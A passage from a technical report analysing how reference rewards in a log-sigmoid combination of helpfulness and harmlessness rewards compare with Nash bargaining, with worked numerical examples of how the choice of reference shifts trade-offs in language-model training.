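When z is large under every principle, σ(−z) is close to e^(−z) and 1/sinh(z) is close to twice that. The factor of 2 cancels from the ratio, so the log-sigmoid sum and the product of 2p − 1 make nearly the same trade-offs among completions that are far better than the reference. Their trade-offs differ near the reference, where 1/sinh(z) grows without limit and σ(−z) stays near 1/2.

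An unlimited weight amounts to a veto. As harmlessness falls from z = 0.1 to z = 0, the logarithm of either product of gains falls to minus infinity, and no finite improvement in helpfulness can make up for that. The log-sigmoid sum falls by only 0.049, and raising the centred reward for helpfulness from 1 to 1.2 makes up for it. Since σ(−z) never reaches 1, losing one unit of reward always lowers the log-sigmoid sum by less than one unit. The sum therefore never rules out a completion merely because its reward on one principle falls below the reference, or below any other fixed value.

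A veto does exist on the scale of win probabilities. The slope of log p with respect to p is 1/p, which goes to infinity as p approaches 0, the true disagreement payoff, but no finite reward makes p exactly 0.

Although no principle has a veto, a gain on one can offset only a limited loss on another. The logarithm of a win probability cannot rise above 0, so a completion with a centred reward of 3 for helpfulness can gain only another 0.049 from being more helpful. A fall in harmlessness from z = 0 to z = −1 lowers the sum of logarithms by 0.62, which no amount of extra helpfulness can offset. If the raw rewards were summed instead, one more unit of helpfulness would offset the same fall.

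Even methods that start from unlimited weights tend to cap them. The version of Nash-MTL in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* caps each objective's weight at a fixed maximum to keep training numerically stable. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal et al., 2025) starts from the Inada conditions on utility functions in economics. One of them is that the first morsel of bread is worth infinitely more per gram to a starving person than later ones. Yet the paper's best-performing transformation uses log(r − τ + 1) for rewards above a threshold τ and 2(r − τ) for rewards below it, so its slope never exceeds 2.

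The logarithm in this formula has the form of a Nash term with a disagreement payoff of τ − 1, one unit below the threshold. The formula switches to a straight line before the reward gets that low, so the weight is 1 just above the threshold and 2 everywhere below it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed only the harmlessness reward and compared the result with adding raw rewards. Excluding ties, their model was preferred by an automated judge in 75% of comparisons for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness, so the transformation improved harmlessness without giving it a veto.

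### Why a higher reference still helps a principle

A looser reading of the analogy asks only whether a reference reward works in the same direction as a disagreement payoff. It does. Suppose completion A has a higher reward than completion B under one principle. As that principle's reference reward rises, the log-sigmoid sum shifts in A's favour at a rate of

σ(zA) − σ(zB),

which is positive because A has the higher reward. In a Nash product, raising the party's disagreement payoff d shifts the logarithm in A's favour at a rate of

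1/(uB − d) − 1/(uA − d),

which is also positive, as long as both utilities exceed d.

The result holds for every pair of completions, so it carries over to the KL-penalised policy. Raising one principle's reference reward makes completions with higher reward under that principle more probable relative to those with lower reward. At the exact optimum, the policy's average reward under that principle therefore cannot fall, however many other principles there are.

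*Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987) reports the corresponding property in bargaining theory. Under the best-known bargaining solutions, including Nash's, a party gets more when its own fallback improves. Other parties may gain too. *On the sensitivity matrix of the Nash bargaining solution* (2007) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a local version of the stronger property, that only this party gains, to hold under Nash's rule. Similarly, in training with three principles, if harmless completions also tend to be accurate, a higher reference for harmlessness could improve accuracy while reducing helpfulness.

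A higher reference could help for two reasons that don't involve a fallback. One is that it acts like a weight. Wang and colleagues add the transformed rewards without weights and write that the choice of reference plays a similar role, because a lower reference for one reward lets it saturate sooner, so training concentrates on the other. Unlike an ordinary weight, the effective weight σ(−z) shrinks as a completion improves. It also stays between 0 and 1, so however high the reference, the principle can count at most as much as its raw reward would with a weight of 1. A fallback can have a far stronger effect. If one party could get all 100 euros without a deal, Nash's rule would give it all 100.

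The other explanation is risk aversion. Economists measure it as −u''/u', where u' and u'' are the first and second derivatives of the utility function. For win probability as a function of reward, this works out to 2p − 1. Raising the reference lowers p, so it makes the party less averse to risk at every level of reward. Nash's rule tends to favour the less risk-averse party when the parties divide something with certainty, which is why the risk-neutral party got two thirds of the pie in Garrido-Merchán's example. On a literal reading, then, a principle with a higher reference does better because its utility function has changed, while its disagreement payoff stays at 0.

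For a developer choosing a reference, "disagreement point" is a misleading name. It correctly implies that a higher reference strengthens a principle, but wrongly implies that no principle can end up below its reference. "Target level" would be more accurate, since gains above it count for progressively less and a principle can fall short of it.

### Whether win probability is a utility

Nash's bargaining solution requires utilities that represent how each party ranks lotteries. If a party's utility is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, its utility for a coin flip between them must be 0.5. Win probabilities average in the same way. If A beats the reference with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, a policy that produces each half the time beats the reference half the time.

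But the arithmetic doesn't show that, under a given principle, this coin flip should count as equal to a completion that is certain to match the reference. If B contains instructions for a weapon, the coin flip is probably worse by a sensible standard of harmlessness. Annotators who compare completions one pair at a time never judge such gambles.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue more generally in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that choice frequencies are a poor measure of how much an improvement matters. Nearly everyone would choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one, and accurate medical information over dangerous advice. Both improvements win almost 100% of comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model treats them as equally large. Datasets also usually contain only one comparison of each pair, which is too few to estimate how often people would choose each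 option.

To measure importance directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace one completion with another. They collected answers from five annotators for more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on ordinary choices. Some advantage is unsurprising because the first model was trained on the same kind of label used in the test, but the result still suggests that choices alone miss information about importance. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, likewise note that pairwise comparisons may not be enough to determine people's average cardinal utility, which measures how much better one option is than another.

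*ResponseRank* (2025) is more favourable to comparison data. It argues that a model that learns choice probabilities also learns how strong the preferences are, because the Bradley–Terry model links those probabilities to differences in utility. Whitfill and Slocum's spelling example is a serious problem for this argument, because a choice can be almost unanimous even when little is at stake.

Even if the argument succeeds, it supports using the difference in rewards as the utility, not the win probability. The two can rank gambles differently. A coin flip between centred rewards of 4 and −2 has a higher average reward than a certain reward of 0.5 (1 against 0.5), but a lower average win probability (0.55 against 0.62). If reward is the right utility, the Nash product with the reference as its disagreement point is the product of the centred rewards, z.

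### Rescaling a reward

Nash's rule is scale-invariant, so doubling every win probability under one principle would not change the result. But developers work with rewards, and doubling a reward inside a sigmoid does not scale all the win probabilities by the same factor.

Suppose completion A has centred rewards of 1 and 1, while B has 0.3 and 3. The products of their win probabilities are 0.534 and 0.547, so B ranks first. If the first reward model's outputs double, the centred rewards become 2 and 1 for A and 0.6 and 3 for B. The products are then 0.644 and 0.615, and A ranks first. The product of the centred rewards ranks A first both times, with 1 against 0.9 before the doubling and 2 against 1.8 after.

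Such a change could come from the annotators, since the unit of reward depends on how consistently they choose. The log-sigmoid sum can therefore produce different trade-offs even when the difference in quality between completions stays the same.

Sensitivity to scale also has an advantage, as an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt shows. Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She gives equal credence to two moral theories. Under the first, the choice of donation matters a great deal, and killing the one is slightly better than letting two die. Under the second, not killing matters a great deal, and helping the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk.

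If Jenny applies Nash's rule to each decision separately, she will flip a coin both times, because rescaling has removed any information about which theory has more at stake. On Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's numbers, the coin flips give each theory an expected payoff of 0, while letting the two die and donating to reduce extinction risk would give each 9. Under Nash's rule, she would choose this package only if she treated the two decisions as one.

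A language model has a similar problem because it answers one prompt at a time. Suppose each theory's centred rewards are plus or minus 9.5 on the issue that matters more under that theory and plus or minus 0.5 on the other. On each issue, the log-sigmoid sum is then about −0.97 for following the theory with the larger rewards and −9.97 for following the other. Maximising this sum selects the better package even when the model makes each decision separately. This advantage depends on the reward models using comparable units, an assumption that Nash designed his rule to avoid.

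### Averages and lotteries

Reinforcement learning samples completions, calculates the log-sigmoid sum for each and maximises the average. Nash's rule would first average each principle's utility over the lottery and only then take logarithms. For two principles, and leaving out the KL penalty, the objectives are

E[log p1 + log p2] for training, and log E[p1] + log E[p2] for Nash.

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call Nash's order "scalarized expected return" and the order used in training "expected scalarized return". *AETDICE* (2026) uses these terms and explains that the two orders generally lead to different optimal policies when the combining function is non-linear. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes the training order as a measure of how good each individual outcome is.

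Suppose the full answer to the pyrotechnics prompt has win probabilities of 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.15 for harmlessness, a refusal has 0.15 and 0.95, and a guarded answer has 0.52 for both. A policy that flips a coin between the full answer and the refusal has an average win probability of 0.55 under each principle. Its Nash product is about 0.30, compared with 0.27 for the guarded answer, so the coin flip ranks higher under Nash's rule. But training averages the log-sigmoid sum over individual completions, and the full answer and the refusal each have a product of only 0.14. The average is therefore −1.95 for the coin flip and −1.31 for the guarded answer, so the guarded answer ranks higher under the training objective.

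The difference would remain even if the disagreement point were at the reference. The coin flip beats the reference on average under both principles, so it satisfies Nash's version of individual rationality, even though each completion it can produce scores far below the reference under one of them. Training that averaged the logarithms of gains instead would have to rule out both completions.

*Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) shows that no average of scores can reproduce Nash's preference for lotteries. When an arbitrator must give an indivisible object to one of two people, Nash's rule selects a coin flip over giving it directly to either person. But an arbitrator who maximises expected utility values the coin flip at the average of the two direct allocations, and an average cannot exceed both. The log-sigmoid sum is averaged in the same way, so only the KL penalty favours randomising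 in the trained policy.

Treating each completion as a final agreement and forbidding lotteries might rescue the analogy, because the completion with the highest log-sigmoid sum would then also have the highest Nash product. But Nash's proof that only one rule satisfies his axioms relies on lotteries, and allowing them can change the result. In another of Peitler's examples, the best agreements without lotteries have payoffs of (1, x) and (x, 1), for some x between 0 and 1. If x is 0.5, each agreement has a Nash product of 0.5. A coin flip between them gives each party an expected payoff of 0.75 and raises the product to about 0.56.

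The departure from Nash may be an improvement for training a language model. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that Nash's rule can rate a gamble between extreme outcomes as highly as a real compromise. They doubt that people who want to split a charitable budget between two causes would be equally happy to flip a coin for the whole amount. Someone asking about fireworks gets only one answer, so a policy that alternates between dangerous instructions and refusals does not offer that person a compromise.

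## How changing the reference changes which principle prevails

Suppose a model can give three completions to a prompt, and the reward models for two principles, A and B, score them as follows:

| Completion | Reward under A | Reward under B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| c | −1 | 3 | 2 |

A could be helpfulness and B harmlessness, with completion a as a full answer, b as a compromise and c as a refusal. All three completions have the same sum of raw rewards, so a developer who uses that sum has no reason to train the model towards any one of them. The log-sigmoid sum breaks the tie, and which completion scores highest depends on the reference rewards. The calculations with these completions are illustrations original to this report.

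### Raising one principle's reference

Let s be A's reference reward, and keep B's at 0. The product of the two win probabilities is

1/[(1 + e^(−zA))(1 + e^(−zB))],

where zA and zB are the centred rewards. Multiplying out the denominator gives

1 + e^(−zA) + e^(−zB) + e^(−(zA + zB)).

The last term is the same for all three completions, because their rewards have the same sum. The winner is therefore the completion with the smallest e^(−zA) + e^(−zB), which is

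- e^(s−3) + e for a,
- e^(s−1) + e^(−1) for b,
- e^(s+1) + e^(−3) for c.

Setting these equal in pairs gives a tie between a and b at s = 2 and between b and c at s = −2. The log-sigmoid sum therefore ranks c first when A's reference is below −2, b first when it is between −2 and 2, and a first when it is above 2. Raising A's reference reward by a little over four units can change the top-ranked completion from B's favourite to A's, even though the completions and their rewards stay the same.

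Training doesn't simply select the winner, because the KL penalty keeps some probability on the other completions. If the starting policy gives each completion a probability of one third and γ = 1, the trained probabilities are proportional to the products of the win probabilities:

| A's reference | a | b | c | Average reward under A | Average reward under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 14% | 38% | 48% | 0.31 | 1.69 |
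| 0 | 24% | 51% | 24% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 56% | 37% | 7% | 1.98 | 0.02 |

As A's reference rises, a becomes more probable and c less probable. The probability of b rises and then falls, because b becomes more probable relative to c but less probable relative to a. A weaker KL penalty makes these changes more abrupt. With γ = 0.1, the most probable completion has 92% of the probability at a reference of −5, and about 99% or more at 0 and 3.

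Lowering A's reference below −5 would change little, and even an infinitely low reference would leave c at 49%. All three completions already beat the reference with probability at least 0.98, so A has almost no influence and B's preferences largely determine the policy. Raising the reference, however far, would bring a to at most 70%.

### A limit on what one reference can do

These limits follow from a bound on how much any principle can contribute to the comparison between two completions. Suppose their rewards under the principle are h and l, with h higher than l. The principle's log margin for the completion it prefers is the difference between the two log-sigmoids:

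M(s) = log σ(h − s) − log σ(l − s) = log[(1 + e^(s−l))/(1 + e^(s−h))].

Raising the reference always enlarges this margin, since its slope, σ(h − s) − σ(l − s), is positive. When s is very low, both exponentials are close to 0 and so is M. To find the upper limit, multiply the denominator by e^(h−l):

e^(h−l)(1 + e^(s−h)) = e^(h−l) + e^(s−l).

Since e^(h−l) is greater than 1, the right-hand side is greater than the numerator, 1 + e^(s−l). The fraction is therefore always less than e^(h−l), and M is always less than h − l. As s increases, M approaches h − l, so raising a principle's reference can increase its log margin toward the gap in raw rewards.

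The margin is exactly half the gap between the two rewards when the reference lies halfway between them. This is why a and b tie at s = 2. B's rewards are 1 for b and −1 for a, and its reference of 0 is halfway between them, so its margin for b is 1. A's rewards are 3 for a and 1 for b, so its margin for a is also 1 when its reference is 2.

If B's reward for a completion is low enough, no reference for A can put that completion first. If a is replaced by a completion with rewards of 3 from A and −4 from B, B's log margin for b becomes 3.70, but A's log margin for the new completion can't exceed 2. The new completion therefore ranks below b however high A's reference is. To put it first, the developer would have to lower B's reference.

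A Nash product of raw gains has no such limit. If t is A's disagreement payoff, A's log margin for a reward of 3 over a reward of 1 is log[(3 − t)/(1 − t)], which grows without bound as t approaches 1. If B's disagreement payoff is −5, both completions are acceptable to B. Of the two, the one with rewards of 3 and −4 then has the larger product whenever t is between 0.6 and 1.

### The classical solution on the same completions

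Nash's bargaining solution also allows lotteries. The completions a, b and c lie on a straight line, so lotteries between a and c can produce every pair of expected rewards (x, 2 − x) with x from −1 to 3. With a disagreement point of (t, 0), the Nash product is

(x − t)(2 − x),

which is largest at x = (2 + t)/2. Raising A's disagreement payoff by one unit therefore raises A's expected reward by half a unit and lowers B's by the same amount. This holds for t from −4 to 2.

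Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe the same calculation geometrically for bargains between two options. They extend the line through the options in both directions until each end reaches one party's disagreement payoff. With equal weights, the solution is the midpoint of this extended line, or the nearest available point if the midpoint is unavailable. For t = 0, the line runs from (0, 2) to (2, 0), and its midpoint is (1, 1), the rewards of b. For t = −5, it runs from (−5, 7) to (2, 0). Its midpoint, (−1.5, 3.5), is unavailable, so the solution is c.

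The following table compares the two rules. The trained average again uses γ = 1 and a uniform starting policy.

| A's reference or disagreement payoff | Highest log-sigmoid sum | Trained average reward under A | Expected reward under A in the classical solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | c | 0.31 | −1 |
| −2 | b and c tie | 0.48 | 0 |
| 0 | b | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | a and b tie | 1.69 | 2 |
| 3 | a | 1.98 | no agreement |

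The classical solution moves smoothly along the line, but the completion with the highest log-sigmoid sum changes abruptly at −2 and 2. The KL penalty smooths the trained average but doesn't make the policy match the classical solution. At t = 2, the only outcome that leaves neither party worse off is the disagreement point itself, (2, 0), and above 2 there is no such outcome. The log-sigmoid sum still ranks the completions in A's favour, even though completion a gives B a reward below B's reference.

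A low reference can also cancel an explicit weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that the weighted Nash solution could select the option favoured by a theory in which someone has only 1% credence, if disagreement would be far worse than either option according to the more credible theory. Either option would then be such a large improvement on disagreement for the more credible theory that it would have almost no bargaining power.

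Suppose in this example that A has a weight of 0.99, B has a weight of 0.01, and B's disagreement payoff is 0. The classical solution selects c outright only if A's disagreement payoff is below −298. With the same weights, the log-sigmoid sum ranks c first once A's reference falls below about −6.8. When the reference t is very low, A's log margins shrink exponentially in the log-sigmoid sum as t falls, but only in proportion to 1/|t| in the Nash product.

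With γ = 1, the change in ranking would hardly affect the trained policy, because the differences in utility are tiny. But some methods use only the ranking, including best-of-k sampling, which Wang and colleagues also tested. It draws k completions from the starting model and returns the one with the highest combined score. If all three completions were in the sample, it would return c, however small its lead.

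### Moving both references together

A developer might instead raise or lower the references for all principles at once. For a, b and c, this never changes the ranking. If the references are s for A and t for B, the quantity to minimise is

e^(s−rA) + e^(t−rB) = e^t [e^((s−t)−rA) + e^(−rB)].

The factor e^t is the same for every completion, so the ranking depends only on s − t. When the references are equal, b ranks first.

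The common level affects how strongly training favours b. With γ = 1 and a uniform starting policy, b's trained probability is 34% when both references are −5, 51% when they are 0, and 35% when they are 5. It peaks at 54% when both references equal b's own rewards of 1. The probability is lower at very low references because all the win probabilities are close to 1, and at very high references because only the sums of the raw rewards matter, and these tie.

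When the sums differ, moving the references together can change which completion wins. For example, a lopsided completion with rewards (5, 0) has a higher sum than a balanced one with rewards (2, 2), 5 against 4, but does much worse under the second principle.

| Both references | Product for (5, 0) | Product for (2, 2) | Ranked first | Trained probability of (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.99995 | 0.99999 | balanced | 50% |
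| 0 | 0.497 | 0.776 | balanced | 39% |
| 10 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | lopsided | 73% |

The trained probabilities assume that the starting policy gives each completion an even chance and that γ = 1. The ranking changes when both references reach about 4.15. A developer who raises every reference to demand more of the model under each principle may therefore get a rule under which the model more readily sacrifices one principle for another.

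The classical solution responds in the opposite direction. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the balanced completion ranks first, with a product of 2 × 2 = 4 against 5 × 0 = 0 for the lopsided one. With a disagreement point of (−10, −10), the lopsided completion ranks first, with a product of 15 × 10 = 150 against 12 × 12 = 144. The two completions tie when the disagreement point is (−4, −4).

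Allowing lotteries makes the change gradual. If q is the probability of the lopsided completion and both disagreement payoffs are d, the Nash product is (2 + 3q − d)(2 − 2q − d). For d from −10 up to 2, it is largest at q = (2 − d)/12, so the probability of the lopsided completion is one sixth at d = 0 and reaches 1 at d = −10. If d is above 0, the lopsided completion on its own is unacceptable to the second party.

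### Why the two rules respond in opposite directions

The log-sigmoid has two limits:

- When z is far below 0, log σ(z) is approximately z.
- When z is far above 0, log σ(z) is approximately −e^(−z).

When the references are far above every completion's rewards, each log-sigmoid is close to the raw reward minus a constant, so the total ranks completions by the sum of their raw rewards. The lopsided completion wins by 5 to 4. Wang and colleagues note that, for a single reward, a reference far above the rewards makes the transformation "effectively a constant offset".

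With very low references, the log-sigmoid sum ranks completions by −(e^(−r1) + e^(−r2)), which the lower reward dominates. The balanced completion ranks first because its sum in parentheses is smaller, at 2e^(−2) = 0.271, compared with e^(−5) + e^0 = 1.007 for the lopsided one. If the two rewards start out equal, no gain under one principle can make up for a loss of more than log 2, or about 0.69 units, under the other.

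In a Nash product, moving the disagreement payoff d far below every available payoff is equivalent to adding a large constant to every reward, so the product ranks completions much as the sum of the rewards would. If d is just below a party's payoff u, the logarithm of that party's gain, log(u − d), falls steeply as u approaches d, so the product mainly protects the party with little gain.

Each principle contributes a term f to the total, and the rule favours balance more when f bends more sharply, as measured by −f''/f'. For log(u − d), this ratio is 1/(u − d), which increases with d, so raising every disagreement payoff makes the rule favour balance more. For log σ(z), the ratio is the win probability σ(z), which decreases as the reference rises, so raising every reference makes the rule favour balance less.

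The generalised p-means in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) help show how strict the log-sigmoid sum can become. These rules combine several positive payoffs into one number, which is the lowest payoff at p = −∞, the harmonic mean at p = −1, the geometric mean at p = 0, and the ordinary average at p = 1.

If e^r is the payoff to each principle, then with very high common references the log-sigmoid sum ranks completions by the geometric mean of the payoffs, because a product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum. With very low common references, it ranks them by the harmonic mean. The lopsided completion has a geometric mean of 12.2 and a harmonic mean of 2.0, while both means are 7.4 for the balanced completion.

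No common reference can make the rule as strict as choosing the completion with the highest minimum reward. For example, even with very low references, a completion with rewards of 5 and 1.5 ranks above one with rewards of 2 and 2, although its minimum reward is lower.

Very low references also weaken training. Once every completion has a win probability near 1, there is little utility to gain, and the KL penalty keeps the policy close to where it started. Wang and colleagues used weaker KL penalties with the transformed reward than with the raw reward to reach the same divergence from the starting model. A rule whose ranking strongly favours balance may therefore have little effect on the trained policy unless the developer also reduces γ.

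### Separate bargains for separate prompts

Developers usually set reference rewards separately for each training prompt. In the KL-penalised objective, each prompt has its own term, which doesn't depend on the probabilities chosen for other prompts, so the ideal policy can be found one prompt at a time. In bargaining terms, each prompt is a separate negotiation, and its reference rewards are the disagreement point. A principle's loss on one prompt therefore can't be traded for a gain on another.

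Using a single number as the reference on every prompt would still leave the problems separate, but it would let the reward model's arbitrary constant influence each result. Suppose A's reference is 0 on every prompt, and on one of them the reward model subtracts 3 from all of A's rewards. The centred rewards for a, b and c are then the same as with a reference of 3, so a wins instead of b. A reference completion avoids this because the constant cancels.

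In practice, training on one prompt can still change the answers to similar ones, because one network produces all the completions. A developer may also adjust γ until the average KL divergence reaches a chosen target. Low references on some prompts would then leave more of the allowed divergence for others, because training moves the policy little where all its completions already score well. These effects change how far the policy moves on each prompt, but they don't create an exchange of concessions between principles.

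Settling each prompt separately can leave both principles with lower average rewards than a trade across prompts would. Suppose the model faces two prompts equally often. On prompt 1, it can give a completion with rewards (4, −1) for principles A and B, or one with rewards (1, 1). On prompt 2, the options are (−1, 4) and (1, 1). With all reference rewards at 0, the product of the sigmoids is 0.26 for each lopsided completion and 0.53 for each balanced one. The log-sigmoid sum is therefore higher for the balanced completion on both prompts, and each principle receives an average reward of 1. If A prevailed on prompt 1 and B on prompt 2, each would receive an average of 1.5.

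A joint Nash bargain over average rewards, with a disagreement point of (0, 0), would select this trade because 1.5 × 1.5 exceeds 1 × 1. The log-sigmoid sum also selects it if every reference is above about 3.15. At that level, the rule is close enough to a sum of raw rewards that a gain of 3 under one principle outweighs a loss of 2 under the other. A sum of raw rewards favours the same policy whether the developer adds them prompt by prompt or in total.

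Whether trading is desirable depends on what the average reward represents. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) discusses methods that require the expected cost of a model's completions to be at most 0, where a positive cost means a completion is unsafe. The paper describes a danger it calls "safety compensation". If one prompt gets a very safe completion with a cost of −3 and another gets an unsafe completion with a cost of 2, the average is −0.5, so the model meets the requirement even though one user receives an unsafe answer.

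The same danger applies to the trade between prompts 1 and 2. If B is harmlessness, extra caution on prompt 2 doesn't undo the harm from the answer to prompt 1. *It's a matter of timescale* considers a similar choice for agents that receive several kinds of reward over a series of steps. It recommends applying a non-linear utility separately at each step when the combination of rewards at that step matters on its own, such as when a designer wants to penalise dangerous combinations. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* reports that researchers prefer to combine average payoffs when a policy runs many times and its rewards accumulate. Helpfulness might accumulate this way across a user's routine requests, but later refusals can't compensate for a single answer that enables a serious attack.

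### Jenny's two choices

Jenny's decisions about killing and about a charitable budget show what separate bargains can cost when the parties care about different decisions. The two theories to which she gives equal credence are a utilitarian one and a common-sense one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's payoffs for the four combinations of choices are the sums of these amounts:

| Choice | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
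|---|---|---|
| Kill one | 0.5 | −9.5 |
| Let two die | −0.5 | 9.5 |
| Reduce extinction risk | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| Support homeless people | −9.5 | 0.5 |

For the decision about killing alone, the anti-utopia point is (−0.5, −9.5). With that as the disagreement point, if Jenny kills the one person with probability q, the utilitarian theory gains q over its worst payoff and the common-sense theory gains 19(1 − q). The product, 19q(1 − q), is largest at q = 1/2. The constant 19 doesn't affect the best q, so Jenny flips a fair coin even though the common-sense theory has 19 times as much at stake. The same calculation gives a coin flip for the budget too. The expected payoffs from the two separate bargains are (0, 0).

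A joint bargain has four options and lotteries between them. Letting two die and reducing extinction risk gives payoffs of (9, 9). The anti-utopia point is now (−10, −10), so this combination has a Nash product of 19 × 19 = 361, compared with 10 × 10 = 100 for the two coin flips. No lottery has a higher product. The combination follows each theory's preference on the decision where that theory has more at stake.

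Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a serious difficulty for Nash's rule. Ideally, a person would bargain over a complete plan for every future decision, but nobody can do that. A usable method should therefore give similar answers whether someone considers decisions separately or together. Maximising expected moral value passes this test when the theories agree that the decisions are separable, because the values add up. In the published version of their paper, they leave open whether the bargaining approach is better or worse overall than one version of maximising expected moral value.

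Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* gives a less dramatic example. A student has 40% credence in a theory that prioritises existential risk and 60% in one that prioritises poverty, and must choose a career and decide where to donate. Bargaining over each choice separately would suggest dividing both the career and the donations between the causes, although a divided career may achieve little in either field. If the theories bargain over both choices together, the student might specialise in one cause and give much more money to the other. The essay treats the difficulty of deciding how much to include in a bargain as an ordinary planning problem, not an objection to bargaining.

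*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) gives a more definite answer. It proposes decisionism, the principle that a person's options are the plans they can decide on at the time. Jenny can decide on both of her choices at once, so she should treat them as a single bargain and choose the combination worth (9, 9). She can't decide on every action for the rest of her life, so she needn't bargain over all of them.

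Decisionism seems to have different implications for a language model and its developer. A model answering one user can choose only that completion and perhaps some later steps in the conversation. The developer chooses a training objective for all prompts and could, in theory, let the principles bargain over the whole policy. Decisionism therefore doesn't justify a separate bargain for each prompt just because the model receives prompts one at a time.

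If Jenny's payoffs are treated as rewards and all references are 0, the log-sigmoid sum chooses her better combination without a joint bargain, but other references can change that choice. With references of 0 on the decision about killing, the common-sense theory's log margin for letting two die is 9.5, and the utilitarian theory's margin for killing is 0.5. If the common-sense theory's reference for this decision is lowered to −11.5, two units below its worst option, its margin falls to 0.13. Killing then ranks first, even though the two options differ by 19 units under the common-sense theory and by only 1 unit under the utilitarian theory.

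## Which completions or policies are used as the reference

Developers set reference rewards by hand or take them from stock refusals, human-written answers or samples from the reference policy. If A is helpfulness and B is harmlessness, the ranking of completions a, b and c depends on the helpfulness reference minus the harmlessness reference. The cautious completion c ranks first when that difference is below −2, the compromise b when it is between −2 and 2, and the full answer a when it is above 2.

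### A canned refusal

Wang and colleagues suggest counting a completion as harmless if annotators would judge it less harmful than a stock reply such as "I am unable to answer that question". This reference takes little compute because the developer only has to score one short sentence for each prompt.

A refusal is a sensible standard for harmlessness alone, but using it for helpfulness as well tilts the result. Suppose a curt refusal gets rewards of −2 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness. The centred rewards are then:

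| Completion | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Product of win probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (full answer) | 5 | −4 | 0.018 |
| b (compromise) | 3 | −2 | 0.114 |
| c (cautious reply) | 1 | 0 | 0.366 |

Completion c, which has the highest harmlessness reward, now ranks first, whereas b ranks first with references of (0, 0). With γ = 1 and a uniform starting policy, training gives c a probability of 74%, up from 24%. Further gains in helpfulness count for little because every completion is already more helpful than the refusal, while harmlessness keeps a large marginal weight because no completion is more harmless than the refusal.

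Nash's rule can select only c here, because only c leaves neither party worse off than (−2, 3). Even c gives harmlessness no gain.

The same reference weakens training on ordinary prompts. Almost any answer to a cooking question is more helpful than a refusal, so the difference between a fair answer and a good one has little effect on the reward.

A developer can avoid the tilt by keeping the refusal as the reference for harmlessness and using a thorough answer for helpfulness. If each reference gets a reward of 3 under its own principle, b ranks first again.

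### A human-written answer

*Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes earlier training methods that subtract the reward of a human-written completion, or of a sample from the model trained on such completions. Subtraction alone leaves the best policy unchanged. But when the difference is passed through a sigmoid, the human-written completion becomes the standard for what counts as good, so the instructions the writers followed can affect which principle prevails.

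In fact, any single completion that serves as the reference for every principle has an advantage over its rivals. Its own win probability is 1/2 under each principle. Another completion can outrank it only if its raw rewards have a higher sum, because the curve of log σ bends downwards. For centred rewards z1 and z2, this means that

log σ(z1) + log σ(z2) ≤ 2 log σ((z1 + z2)/2).

The right-hand side exceeds the reference's own score, 2 log(1/2), only when z1 + z2 is positive. Completions a, b and c all have the same sum, so the log-sigmoid sum is highest for whichever one is the reference. For example, it favours a if the writers aimed to be as useful as possible and produced a, but c if they were cautious and produced c.

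To outrank the reference, a completion needs a higher sum of raw rewards, but a higher sum is not always enough. With b as the reference, a completion with rewards of 5 and −2 has a higher sum than b (3 against 2) but a lower product (0.05 against 0.25). If a completion's rewards differ only slightly from the reference's, it outranks the reference whenever its sum is higher by more than a negligible amount, because both marginal weights are 1/2 at the reference.

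Wang and colleagues recommend a reference that represents a good completion, that the model can plausibly match, and that lies where the reward model makes meaningful predictions. An expert's answer easily meets the first condition but may fail the other two. If the model cannot come close to it under any principle, all the centred rewards are far below zero and the rule approaches a sum of raw rewards. A reward model trained only on comparisons between machine-written completions may also score human prose unreliably.

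### Quantiles of the reference policy's rewards

A developer can instead sample many completions of a prompt from the reference policy, score them and use a chosen quantile of the rewards, such as the 85th percentile, as the reference reward. Subtracting this reward cancels the reward model's arbitrary constant, just as subtracting a reference completion's reward does.

Wang and colleagues drew 64 completions per prompt and trained two small predictors, one for the mean reward and one for the standard deviation. They assumed the rewards were normally distributed and set the reference to the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, about 0.7 for the 75th percentile.

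The assumption that rewards are normally distributed can fail when a model either answers or refuses. If 70% of the samples are refusals with a helpfulness reward of −1 and the rest are answers with a reward of 3, the median is −1. The normal approximation puts the median at the mean, 0.2, although no sample has that reward.

Whom a quantile favours depends on what the reference policy already does. Suppose it produces a 70% of the time, b 20% and c 10%:

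| Quantile | Helpfulness reference | Harmlessness reference | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 3 | −1 | a |
| 85th | 3 | 1 | a and b tie |
| 95th | 3 | 3 | b |

The median reflects the model's tendency to answer in full, since a typical sample is already very helpful and not very harmless. A high quantile moves each reference towards the best the model can do under that principle alone. So using the same quantile for both principles doesn't make the references neutral.

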